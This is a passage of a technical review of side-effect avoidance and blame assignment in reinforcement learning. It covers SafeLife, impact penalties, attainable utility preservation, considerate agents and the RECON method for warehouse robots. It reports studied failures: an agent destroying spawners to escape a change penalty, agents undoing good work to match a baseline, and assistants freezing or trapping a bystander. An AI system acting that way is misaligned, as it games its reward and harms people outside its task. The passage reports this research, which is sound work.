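*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) adds a player to Conway's Game of Life and keeps the original rules for cells on a grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of the eight cells around it are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. A square block of four living cells is stable because each has three living neighbours. If a player adds a fifth cell against one side of the block and walks away, two of the original cells have four living neighbours and die, and the disturbance can spread.

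The agent can move in four directions and create or destroy a cell next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, 1 for each red cell it removes and 1 for reaching the exit, and it loses points if its work comes undone. Many levels also contain green patterns, which have no effect on the reward. These are often beside or among the cells the agent needs to change, so a careless agent destroys them in the process.

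Some levels have spawners, which keep producing new cells at random. The tasks are building patterns, removing them and finding the exit, and the benchmark has 100 fixed levels for each. In the exit levels, the agent can walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon grow back. An agent can leave a building or removal level after completing half the task, so it can skip parts that it can't do safely.

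### Damage compared with an untouched board

SafeLife scores damage by comparing the agent's board with a copy on which the agent never acted. Because many patterns keep changing, it runs each board for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains a green cell. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other by moving, adding or removing cells. Moving a cell *d* squares adds tanh(*d*/5) to the total, which is about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and never more than 1. A cell that has appeared or vanished adds 1.

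Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, give an example with seven green cells. The agent places a cell beside one of the green structures, and four green cells die. Dividing the four dead cells by the original seven gives a score of 0.57. A board with no damage scores 0, and one with every green cell destroyed scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the agent causes many new green cells to grow, so it measures change more than harm. Burden and colleagues point out that whether extra green cells are worse than dead ones depends on what the cells represent.

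A plain count of dead teammates has no untouched board to compare with. It includes teammates who would have died whatever the agent did.

### Why the agent never sees the score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) set the precedent for hidden scores. Each of its small environments has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which it never observes. In one environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal, loses 1 per step and has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent could push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall, but the box's position does not affect the reward.

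Leike and colleagues acknowledge that grading an agent on something it never observes may seem unfair, but they argue that such situations are likely wherever safety matters, and that an algorithm could still find the right behaviour despite a flawed reward.

Wainwright and Eckersley insist that SafeLife's score be used only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to spare green cells, and the test could no longer show whether the agent would spare anything else. They would even count it as cheating to penalise changes to green cells but not to yellow ones. A count of friendly kills has the same problem once the reward penalises friendly kills, as it did in the air-combat study, because a low count then shows only that the agents learned that one rule.

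Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, partly separated training from testing. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, using a signal that SafeLife can give at every step. They then trained a second agent on the task and penalised it when its action probabilities differed greatly from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task in still levels could, without further training, guide agents on other tasks and in levels with spawners. The results were competitive with those from subtracting the signal directly from each agent's reward. They kept the end-of-episode score for testing, on levels that the agents had not trained on.

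More training on the task does not replace such methods. Burden and colleagues used two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train agents to build patterns, and tested each in 13,000 episodes.

| Agent | Levels passed | Average damage score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68% | 0.32 |
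| PPO, 30 million steps | 71% | 0.24 |
| Random actions | 10% | 0.69 |

The safest agent passed the fewest levels, much like the Pommerman agents that never killed a teammate because they had stopped placing bombs. PPO agents did the most damage in episodes where they earned a moderate reward. Burden and colleagues suggest that in these episodes the agents only partly knew what to do.

### A penalty for every changed cell

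Wainwright and Eckersley tried the simplest impact penalty they could. The agent lost a fixed amount of reward for each cell that changed from its starting state and regained it if the cell changed back. Cells in the agent's goals were exempt.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Share of possible points | Damage to green cells | Damage to yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, still board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
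| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Removal, still board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Removal, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty worked moderately well on still boards. In the removal task, a penalty of 1 reduced damage by about 30% and points by about 8%. Only the agent can change a still board, so a penalty for change applies only to changes the agent caused.

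With spawners, a penalty of 0.5 led to ten times as much damage to the yellow cells. Each new yellow cell counted as a change, and the agent could stop the changes by destroying the spawners. *Introducing SafeLife*, by Partnership on AI, which released the game, describes an agent doing this before it turned to its task. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent did almost no damage because it hardly acted. In levels where agents only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share that reached it from 64% to 7% without making the agents any safer.

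### Baselines: what to compare the world with

Many impact penalties have the same general form:

reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the current state is from a baseline, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The penalty for changed cells uses the start of the level as its baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this choice can lead an agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause. In their example, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that loses reward for any irreversible change since the start will take the dish off the belt so that the customer can't eat it. In a team, the same penalty could lead an agent to obstruct its teammates' work.

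Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. SafeLife uses a version of this baseline to score agents, which causes no problem because the episode has already ended. Used during training, the baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase can count as a departure from the baseline. The agent may therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded for pulling a teammate out of danger could have a similar reason to put the teammate back in danger.

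The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this problem. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on the latest step only. The agent receives a penalty once for each change, when it happens, and undoing the change later does not cancel the penalty.

Comparing single steps can miss delayed harm. In Pommerman, nobody is hurt on the step when an agent places a bomb. Ten steps later, the bomb explodes whether or not the agent does anything then, so the explosion is also part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues handle this by simulating both versions of the world forwards, with the agent idle, and comparing what happens in each. To detect that a bomb will kill a teammate, the simulation would also have to predict where the teammate will walk.

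Even with these simulations, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to prevent harm it has already set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the penalty. By the same logic, if an agent placed a bomb beside a teammate, kicking the bomb away wouldn't reduce its penalty. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of baseline as unsolved, because a good one would have to encourage agents to prevent such harm without also encouraging them to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

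They also question whether doing nothing is safe, since a driver on a motorway who does nothing will probably crash. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts the lack of a penalty for inaction as an advantage of the stepwise baseline. This is a drawback when a teammate is under attack, because an agent that stands by and watches has, by definition, no impact and so receives no penalty.

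Impact penalties are also hard to calibrate in chaotic environments. If every action eventually changes the weather, every action incurs a large penalty, which grows as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one fails to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty needs some notion of which changes are bad, even though penalties were meant to spare designers from listing those changes.

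### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation measures impact by what the agent could still achieve. The designer chooses a set of *n* auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. The agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is then:

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) × Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

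*R* is the task reward, *λ* is the weight of the penalty and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took the given action and then pursued that goal. Suppose doing nothing would leave the agent able to earn 8 on one goal and 4 on another, and smashing through a pattern would reduce these to 6 and 3. The average change is 1.5, so with *λ* at 0.1 the penalty is 0.15. The penalty for moving a crate is small, since the agent can move it back.

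The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Krakovna and colleagues prefer relative reachability, which counts only losses and averages how much harder each possible state has become for the agent to reach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also penalises only losses.

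In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. An agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. This number served as the auxiliary reward, so the researchers did not have to design one around green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise the number, then 3.9 million learning the task under the penalty as *λ* rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

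The table compares the resulting agents with PPO agents trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward | Damage to green cells |
|---|---|---|
| Building, still board, easy | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Removal, still board, easy | About the same | About 75% |
| Building, still board, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The contrast with the changed-cell penalty is clearest in the task with spawners, where agents trained on that penalty usually earned no reward. In the second and third tasks, the changed-cell penalty prevented more damage, but agents trained on it earned less reward.

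Wainwright and Eckersley expected that avoiding side effects would lower performance unless the goals themselves favoured safety. But Turner and colleagues found that penalised agents earned higher rewards on two of the four tasks. They suggest that the penalty may accidentally guide learning, as reward shaping does. Adding a penalty can't raise the task reward when learning is perfect, so the unpenalised agents must not have found the best policy.

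Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which is hard to explain because more goals had helped in earlier tests on small grids. Raising *λ* to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and at still higher values they stopped moving. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues trained and tested the agents on the same sets of eight levels. With larger sets, damage tended to rise but stayed below that of ordinary PPO agents.

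Turner and colleagues think one goal may be enough because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve. If so, preserving an agent's ability to achieve almost any goal also protects the pattern. This may be less true of a teammate, whose death could leave most of the agent's own goals as easy to achieve as before.

### Craft-World and the value of a returned key

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measure impact by what others can expect to achieve after the agent has finished. The agent receives *α*<sub>1</sub> times its own reward at every step. On its last step it also receives

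*γ* × *α*<sub>2</sub> × *F*(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the state it leaves behind and *γ* is the discount factor. The weights *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub> are the "caring coefficients". If *α*<sub>2</sub> is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if *α*<sub>1</sub> is 0, it ignores its own reward.

*F* depends on a set of value functions. Each value function *V* gives the reward that someone else could expect from a given state, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that it is the right one. The agent doesn't have to know how many others there are. There are three versions of *F*:

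- expected return: Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)
- worst-case return: the lowest *V*(*s*′) among the value functions that have any chance of being right
- negative change only: Σ *P*(*V*) × min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state at the start

The versions can favour different actions. Suppose an agent has finished with a tool that two others, A and B, are equally likely to need next. Each of them loses 1 point for every step it takes to fetch the tool. With made-up distances, the agent's choices look like this:

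| Where the agent leaves the tool | A | B | Expected | Worst case | Negative change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | −4 | −12 | −8 | −12 | **−8** |
| Halfway between them | −9 | −9 | −9 | **−9** | −10.5 |
| Close to A | −1 | −14 | **−7.5** | −14 | −9 |

The expected return is higher if the agent leaves the tool close to A, because A gains more than B loses, so help to one agent can offset harm to another. The negative-only version gives no credit for A's gain, so the agent leaves the tool alone. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same three kinds of behaviour in a small world where agents take turns playing with a doll. They note that the negative-only version might still allow an agent to do damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

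In Craft-World, agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. Using the factory requires a key, and there is only one. When a second agent starts after the first has left, the first takes the key home if its *α*<sub>2</sub> is 0. At every higher value tested, it puts the key back on its way out. As *α*<sub>2</sub> rises further, the first agent carries extra materials to the factory for the second, losing 12 points, and leaves the key near the entrance. The two agents' combined reward is highest at a middle value. Above that value, the first agent loses points doing work that the second could have done itself for an equal or smaller loss.

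A different version has both agents working at once. The caring agent receives its own reward plus *α*<sub>2</sub> times the other's at every step.

| *α*<sub>2</sub> | Caring agent | Other agent | Total | What the caring agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key when it has finished |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

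The thresholds follow from the rewards. The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once *α*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1/90. It loses 8 points by waiting for the other agent to finish and saves that agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile only when *α*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1. In general, the coefficient must exceed the points the caring agent loses by avoiding the harm divided by the points the other agent would lose from it.

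When the agents act at the same time, this is equivalent to reward sharing. It also helps explain why the amount of sharing needed varies so widely between games. Keeping the key does enormous harm for a tiny gain, so almost any concern for the other agent prevents it. The same rule gives the threshold of one half in Coins.

### What a considerate agent has to know

The other agent in Craft-World follows a fixed script. If the key is missing, it waits by the spot where the caring agent will return the key. A teammate that was also learning might start to rely on the help or grab the key sooner, and the values the caring agent had learned to protect would then be wrong.

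Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observing the environment, simulating it or asking many people to obtain realistic value functions, but they don't specify how to do so. They warn that an agent with the wrong values may do harm while appearing considerate. Rewards on different scales add to the difficulty, because if one person's losses run to thousands of points and another's to tens, using the same coefficient for both gives nearly all the protection to the first.

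The agent also receives the reward for what it leaves behind only when it finishes. If that reward is negative, the agent may do better by never finishing. The four researchers prove that this can't happen if the agent's own reward is negative at every step, there is no discounting, and finishing is always possible.

Caring about one party can also harm a third. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) return to an example from the earlier work. An agent and a person called Bob both want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses a garden belonging to Alice, who loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent crosses the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 points to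 build a fence that keeps Bob out.

The fence saves Alice the 20 points she would lose when Bob crossed, so building it benefits the agent overall only if her coefficient is above 2.5, or slightly higher once Bob's detour is counted. At a coefficient of 10, the saving adds 200 points to the agent's total. Bob's longer walk barely affects the decision, even though the agent gives his points the same weight as its own.

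### One's own options and other agents' options

The relative-reachability and attainable-utility measures consider what the agent itself could still do, whereas Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider what others could do. This makes a large difference in Craft-World. An agent that keeps the key can still enter the factory at any time, so a penalty on its own lost options gives it little reason to put the key back.

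The two approaches lead to similar behaviour when everyone benefits from the same things. An agent that avoids blocking a corridor because it might need the corridor later also keeps it open for everyone else. The results differ when only one agent can hold something at a time, or when someone is of no use to the agent. The penalty protects a teammate only to the extent that the teammate's death would make the agent's auxiliary goals harder to reach. A win-only reward has the same weakness, because it protects teammates only as far as they help the agent win.

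In the 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues also describe a reward based on others' "options", meaning tasks or skills that another agent can start only from certain states. The agent receives a bonus for finishing in a state where the other agent can start one of these. If the other agent will certainly want to make a box and the bonus has a weight of 5, the agent will give up to 5 points to leave the key within reach. The designer needs to know which tasks others may attempt, but not how much each one is worth to them.

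If only a bonus or penalty discourages harm, the agent will always accept the harm for a large enough reward. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) avoids this trade-off by having the agent first rule out actions that are unacceptable for the party in its care, then use its own objective to choose among the rest. The paper also criticises attainable utility preservation for protecting the agent's own options.

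### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

A reward that includes another party's options doesn't help anyone whose options it leaves out. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help a user on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. A bystander on the same grid had its own goals, which the assistant's reward did not include.

The experimenters measured each person's empowerment, meaning how much their choice of action affects where they end up. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions lead to four different squares, and 0 if they all lead to the same square. The experimenters counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table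 shows how often each type disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts per row.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Much of the harm resembles what teammates can still do to each other in games without friendly fire. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no need to go to that corner. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements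 as noise. The other type of assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it may have had less reason to freeze it.

In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant did worse than a random assistant, which presumably also freezes the bystander from time to time. That interference makes the random assistant easier to improve on, which may partly explain the drop to 27% in the other column. The measure covers only three steps, with everyone moving at random after the first action, so it probably captures how boxed in the bystander is better than how the assistant would respond to the bystander.

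Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, which amounts to a caring coefficient of 1 for the bystander. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached its goals more often and the user less often. The method requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

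## Warehouse robots: dividing blame for side effects caused jointly

When a single assistant traps a bystander behind a box, it is clear which agent has to change. In the warehouse that Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulate, robots block a narrow corridor to people only when several of them carry large shelves through it at once. A designer can add a penalty for blocking the corridor, but then has to decide how to divide it among the robots.

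Researchers call this blame assignment, which is credit assignment for a bad result. Most methods compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. They differ in the alternative behavior they use and the information they require to evaluate it.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Amato traces difference rewards to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 2001. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give this formula for agent *i*:

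*D*<sub>i</sub> = *r*(*s*, *u*) − *r*(*s*, *u* with agent *i*'s action replaced by *c*<sub>i</sub>)

*r* is the team reward, *s* is the state, *u* is the list of every agent's actions and *c*<sub>i</sub> is a default action, such as standing still. The second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* actually did, so any change in its action that raises *D*<sub>i</sub> raises the team reward by the same amount. The agent therefore can't increase its own reward by lowering the team's.

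The second term describes something that didn't happen, so calculating it usually takes a simulator and one extra simulation per agent. With a simulator, a designer wouldn't need to know who owned a bomb in Pommerman, because replaying the game without an agent's action would show whether the teammate survived. The designer also has to choose the default action, and the obvious choice, standing still, can be wrong because a robot standing in a corridor blocks it at least as much as one driving through. Removing the robot from the calculation, as in Amato's version, avoids this problem.

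A more basic difficulty is that difference rewards can overcount or miss harm that robots cause jointly. Suppose the penalty is 6 whenever two or more robots with large shelves are in the corridor. If there are exactly two, removing either one would eliminate the penalty, so each robot receives the full 6 and the total is 12. If there are three, removing one still leaves two and the penalty remains. Each robot's difference reward is then 0, so no robot has an incentive to change its route.

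The Shapley value, a standard tool from cooperative game theory, handles both cases. It considers every order in which the robots could have entered the corridor and assigns each robot the average amount by which its arrival raised the penalty. With three robots, the second to arrive always adds 6 and the others add nothing. Each robot comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each receives a penalty of 2. The shares always add up to the joint penalty. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value this way in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* to divide a group's blame among its members.

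Computing an exact Shapley value requires the penalty for every possible subset of robots, which means 8 subsets for three robots, about 34 million for 25 and more than 10<sup>30</sup> for 100. Sampling some of the orders in which robots could join the group gives an approximation, but each sample still requires a simulator or formula to calculate penalties for groups that never formed.

### COMA and QMIX

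Learned methods replace the simulator with estimates from experience. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), the method of Foerster and colleagues, trains one central critic to estimate *Q*, the future team reward that follows from a state and everyone's actions. It then scores each agent's action as follows:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σ *π*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) × *Q*(*s*, *u* with agent *i*'s action replaced by *a*)

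The sum covers all the actions *a* available to agent *i*, and *π*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is the probability that its current policy chooses *a*. COMA therefore compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so nobody has to pick a default action.

Suppose robot 2 is entering the corridor. The critic estimates −6 if robot 1 also enters and 0 if it waits. If robot 1 currently enters half the time, its average estimate is −3. Subtracting that average gives entering a score of −3 and waiting a score of +3, so training will make robot 1 wait more often. But if two other robots are already entering, the estimate is −6 whatever robot 1 does, and both actions score 0. Like a difference reward, COMA misses this kind of jointly caused harm because it changes only one agent's action at a time.

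During training, the critic uses everyone's actions and as much of the full state as is available. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. With five robots and six actions each, a naive critic would need an output for each of 7,776 combinations. COMA feeds the other robots' actions into the network, so it needs only six outputs for the robot it is scoring. In StarCraft battles, COMA did better on average than the other actor-critic methods that Foerster and colleagues tested. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) argue that a fully central critic becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents.

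Their alternative is QMIX, which performed poorly earlier, when SMAC's reward included allied losses. Each agent has a network that scores its own actions from its own observations. A mixing network then combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's future reward. The mixing weights can't be negative, so raising one agent's score never lowers the team's estimate. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-scoring action, and the team gets the combination with the highest estimate. The related method VDN adds the scores instead. Both learn from the team reward alone, without a simulator or a default action. During training, QMIX also uses the full state to set the mixing weights, but the mixing network isn't needed afterwards.

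The corridor example shows where this fails. Suppose each robot that uses the corridor saves the team travel time worth 2 points, and the team still loses 6 points if both enter and block it. The team then gets 0 if both robots wait, 2 if one enters and −2 if both do, so robot 1 should enter if robot 2 waits and wait if robot 2 enters. QMIX can't represent this kind of dependence, which is also why it has trouble in SMAC. Harm that agents cause only together often has this form, although a robot that can see another already in the corridor can take that into account.

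QMIX's scores are also unsuitable for assigning blame. Rashid and colleagues note that one agent's score does not, by itself, estimate any expected reward. It only has to rank that agent's actions correctly.

### How RECON divides a joint penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian wanted to give each robot a penalty of its own, so that the robots could plan separately. Their method, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2025, has four steps:

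1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task and ignores the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for all these plans together.
3. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, an algorithm called RECON divides it among the robots.
4. The robots plan again, with the task as their first priority and their own share of the penalty as the second.

RECON calculates how low the penalty could have been if one robot's part in the situation had been different. It varies only the features that matter for the harm and that the robot can change, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. It keeps the robot's location the same because Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that changing it would give no information about the harm of carrying large shelves together. It also excludes situations the robots could never reach.

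The blame for robot *i* is:

*B*<sub>i</sub> = *R* × *b*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *b*<sub>k</sub>, summed over every robot *k*

*b*<sub>i</sub> = ½ × (*R*<sub>max</sub> + *ε* + *R* − *L*<sub>i</sub>)

- *R* is the current joint penalty.
- *L*<sub>i</sub> is the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have brought about on its own.
- *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest joint penalty possible in any situation.
- *ε* is a very small constant that prevents division by zero.

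Suppose the highest possible penalty is 10 and the current one is 6. Robot 1 could have cut the current penalty to 2, but robot 2 could not have cut it at all. If we ignore *ε*, *b*<sub>1</sub> is ½ × (10 + 4) = 7 and *b*<sub>2</sub> is ½ × (10 + 0) = 5. Robot 1's blame is then 6 × 7/12 = 3.5. Robot 2's is 6 × 5/12 = 2.5, or 42% of the total, even though it could not have reduced the penalty.

The cause is *R*<sub>max</sub>, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian include to keep blame from becoming negative when a robot's every alternative was worse than what it did. If robot 2's best alternative would have raised the penalty to 9, the formula assigns 4 to robot 1 and 2 to robot 2. Robots that are already doing their best do get less blame, as intended, but how much less depends on the penalty for the worst situation anywhere in the warehouse, which may be unrelated to the case. If that penalty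 were 100 instead of 10, the original shares of 3.5 and 2.5 would become 3.06 and 2.94.

The next table compares three ways of dividing a corridor penalty of 6 when the highest possible penalty is 10.

| Robots in the corridor with large shelves | Difference reward | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Two, with a third robot elsewhere | 6, 6 and 0 | 3, 3 and 0 | 2.3, 2.3 and 1.4 |
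| Three | 0 each | 2 each | 2 each |

In the second row, RECON assigns blame to a robot that was nowhere near the corridor. In the third, the same feature of the formula is an advantage. No robot could have cleared the corridor alone, so a difference reward assigns no blame, while RECON defaults to equal shares. RECON gets the same answer as the Shapley value using only each robot's own alternatives.

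Rustagi and Saisubramanian use blame partly to rank the robots, so that only those with the most blame have to plan again. This makes the exact amounts less important. Within a single situation, the robot that could have reduced the penalty most always ranks first, however much blame the formula assigns to the others.

### What it means to put the task first

After RECON has divided the penalty, each robot finds the actions that are best for its task and then chooses the one with the lowest penalty among them. A designer can also allow slack, the amount of task reward a robot may give up to reduce harm. Suppose the route through the corridor takes 20 steps and a detour takes 21. With no slack, the robot uses the corridor no matter how many people it blocks. It takes the detour only if the slack covers the extra step. Increasing the penalty would not change this, but it eventually would if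 the robot used an ordinary weighted sum of task reward and penalty.

Saisubramanian and colleagues had described this ordering for single agents in their survey and warned against using it for safety-critical harm, because the task always takes priority. Rustagi and Saisubramanian limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but don't hinder the task. They also assume that each robot's movements depend only on its own actions.

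A bomb that kills a teammate violates both assumptions, because the team loses a fighter and the dead agent can no longer move. RECON therefore can't be applied directly to friendly fire. It fits cases where the victims, like the people outside the corridor, have no part in the robots' work.

Planning separately also has a drawback. In the warehouse, a robot's description of its situation includes its position and its shelf but not where the other robots are. A robot penalized for taking a large shelf into the corridor will therefore avoid the corridor even when it is empty, if another route is equally good. This may be one reason why only some of the robots need to plan again. If half of them switch to other routes, the rest can keep using the corridor with less risk of meeting one another.

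The monitor also needs information in advance about what counts as harm and how bad each case is. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that its designers have built in this information or that the monitor has learned it from human feedback. RECON can divide the penalty for blocking the corridor only once blocking has been identified as a problem, which it can't do itself. It therefore addresses misplaced blame as a cause of teammate harm, but only after someone else has specified the harm that was left out.

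### Simulations and a trial with two robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated the warehouse and two other tasks, with five layouts for each. In one, underwater robots collect chemical samples and can damage coral when several of them pass close to it. In the other, kitchen robots make soup and should keep food away from the garbage bins.

RECON calculates blame for the robots' original plans. When some robots change routes, they may cause harm in new situations for which RECON hasn't calculated blame. Two extended versions therefore use machine learning to predict penalties for these situations. One also trains on the alternatives that RECON evaluated when assigning blame.

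In all three tasks, RECON and its extended versions led to lower joint penalties than the other methods when half the robots replanned. In some layouts, harm remained even when every robot replanned, because the best way to do the task was harmful. With 100 robots, RECON took about 4 minutes for the underwater task, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen. Difference rewards took 3, 10 and 174 minutes, so RECON's more elaborate comparison adds fairly little time.

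The penalty in these simulations grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor adds hardly anything to the penalty for ten. But this kind of penalty also rises most with the first robot, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that a robot does little or no harm alone, unless the program treats lone robots separately.

The trial with physical robots used two TurtleBots, small wheeled machines popular in research. The table shows how often they were in a harmful state.

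| Method | Harmful states | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |
| RECON, extended version | 10.33% | 5.33 |

The drop to about 10% is far too large to be noise, but the gaps between the other three are close to normal variation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the considerate reward's poor result to the small number of robots, which lowers the joint penalty and makes each robot less cautious.

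The researchers adapted both rival methods themselves. The considerate reward was designed for one agent that looks after others, and their version uses RECON's blame values to calculate how much of the penalty falls on everyone else. The printed formula for the difference reward subtracts the highest penalty a robot could have caused, whereas RECON subtracts the lowest. If the code follows this formula, the adapted method credits a robot for harm it avoided instead of blaming it for harm it could have prevented. The researchers also don't mention giving the rivals machine learning for new situations, which the version of RECON in the trial had. That addition may explain some of RECON's advantage, although plain RECON also did better than the rivals in simulation.

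It is also unclear how much the trial tested joint harm. The Rustagi and Saisubramanian project page describes robots carrying boxes of different sizes, with a penalty when either or both cross a marked spot. One robot could therefore cause harm alone, and in those cases there was no joint blame to divide.

### Coordinating instead of dividing blame

Choudhury and colleagues had avoided dividing the penalty. In their method, robots whose actions can combine to cause harm form a group, and one member keeps a table of the penalty for each combination of actions. Before every step, each robot rules out actions that would sacrifice too much performance on its own task. The robots then exchange messages to find the best combination of the remaining actions.

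A robot in such a group can use a corridor when the others are elsewhere, which isn't possible with RECON's separate plans. But the robots have to observe one another and communicate at every step. Rustagi and Saisubramanian mainly object that the search for the best combination becomes intractable in large problems. Choudhury and colleagues tested teams of four to seven robots, while RECON handled 100.

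Besides the noisy floors, Choudhury and colleagues simulated robots that paint walls and can crowd a narrow corridor. The penalty is 5 when more than one robot is in the corridor, or 10 if a person is also nearby. They also tested robots that learned separately and split each penalty equally. When six robots pushed boxes, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects. Equal splitting removed about 50% and reduced the robots' task performance more.

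Robots given equal penalties gave up different shares of their task reward. In a team of four, one gave up about 22% and another less than 1%. With coordination, the losses ranged from about 0.5% to 7%.

The best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots, but those robots gave up an average of 36% of their task reward, compared with 3% to 7% in the smaller teams. The seven robots also worked in larger areas, so team size may not be the only reason for the difference.

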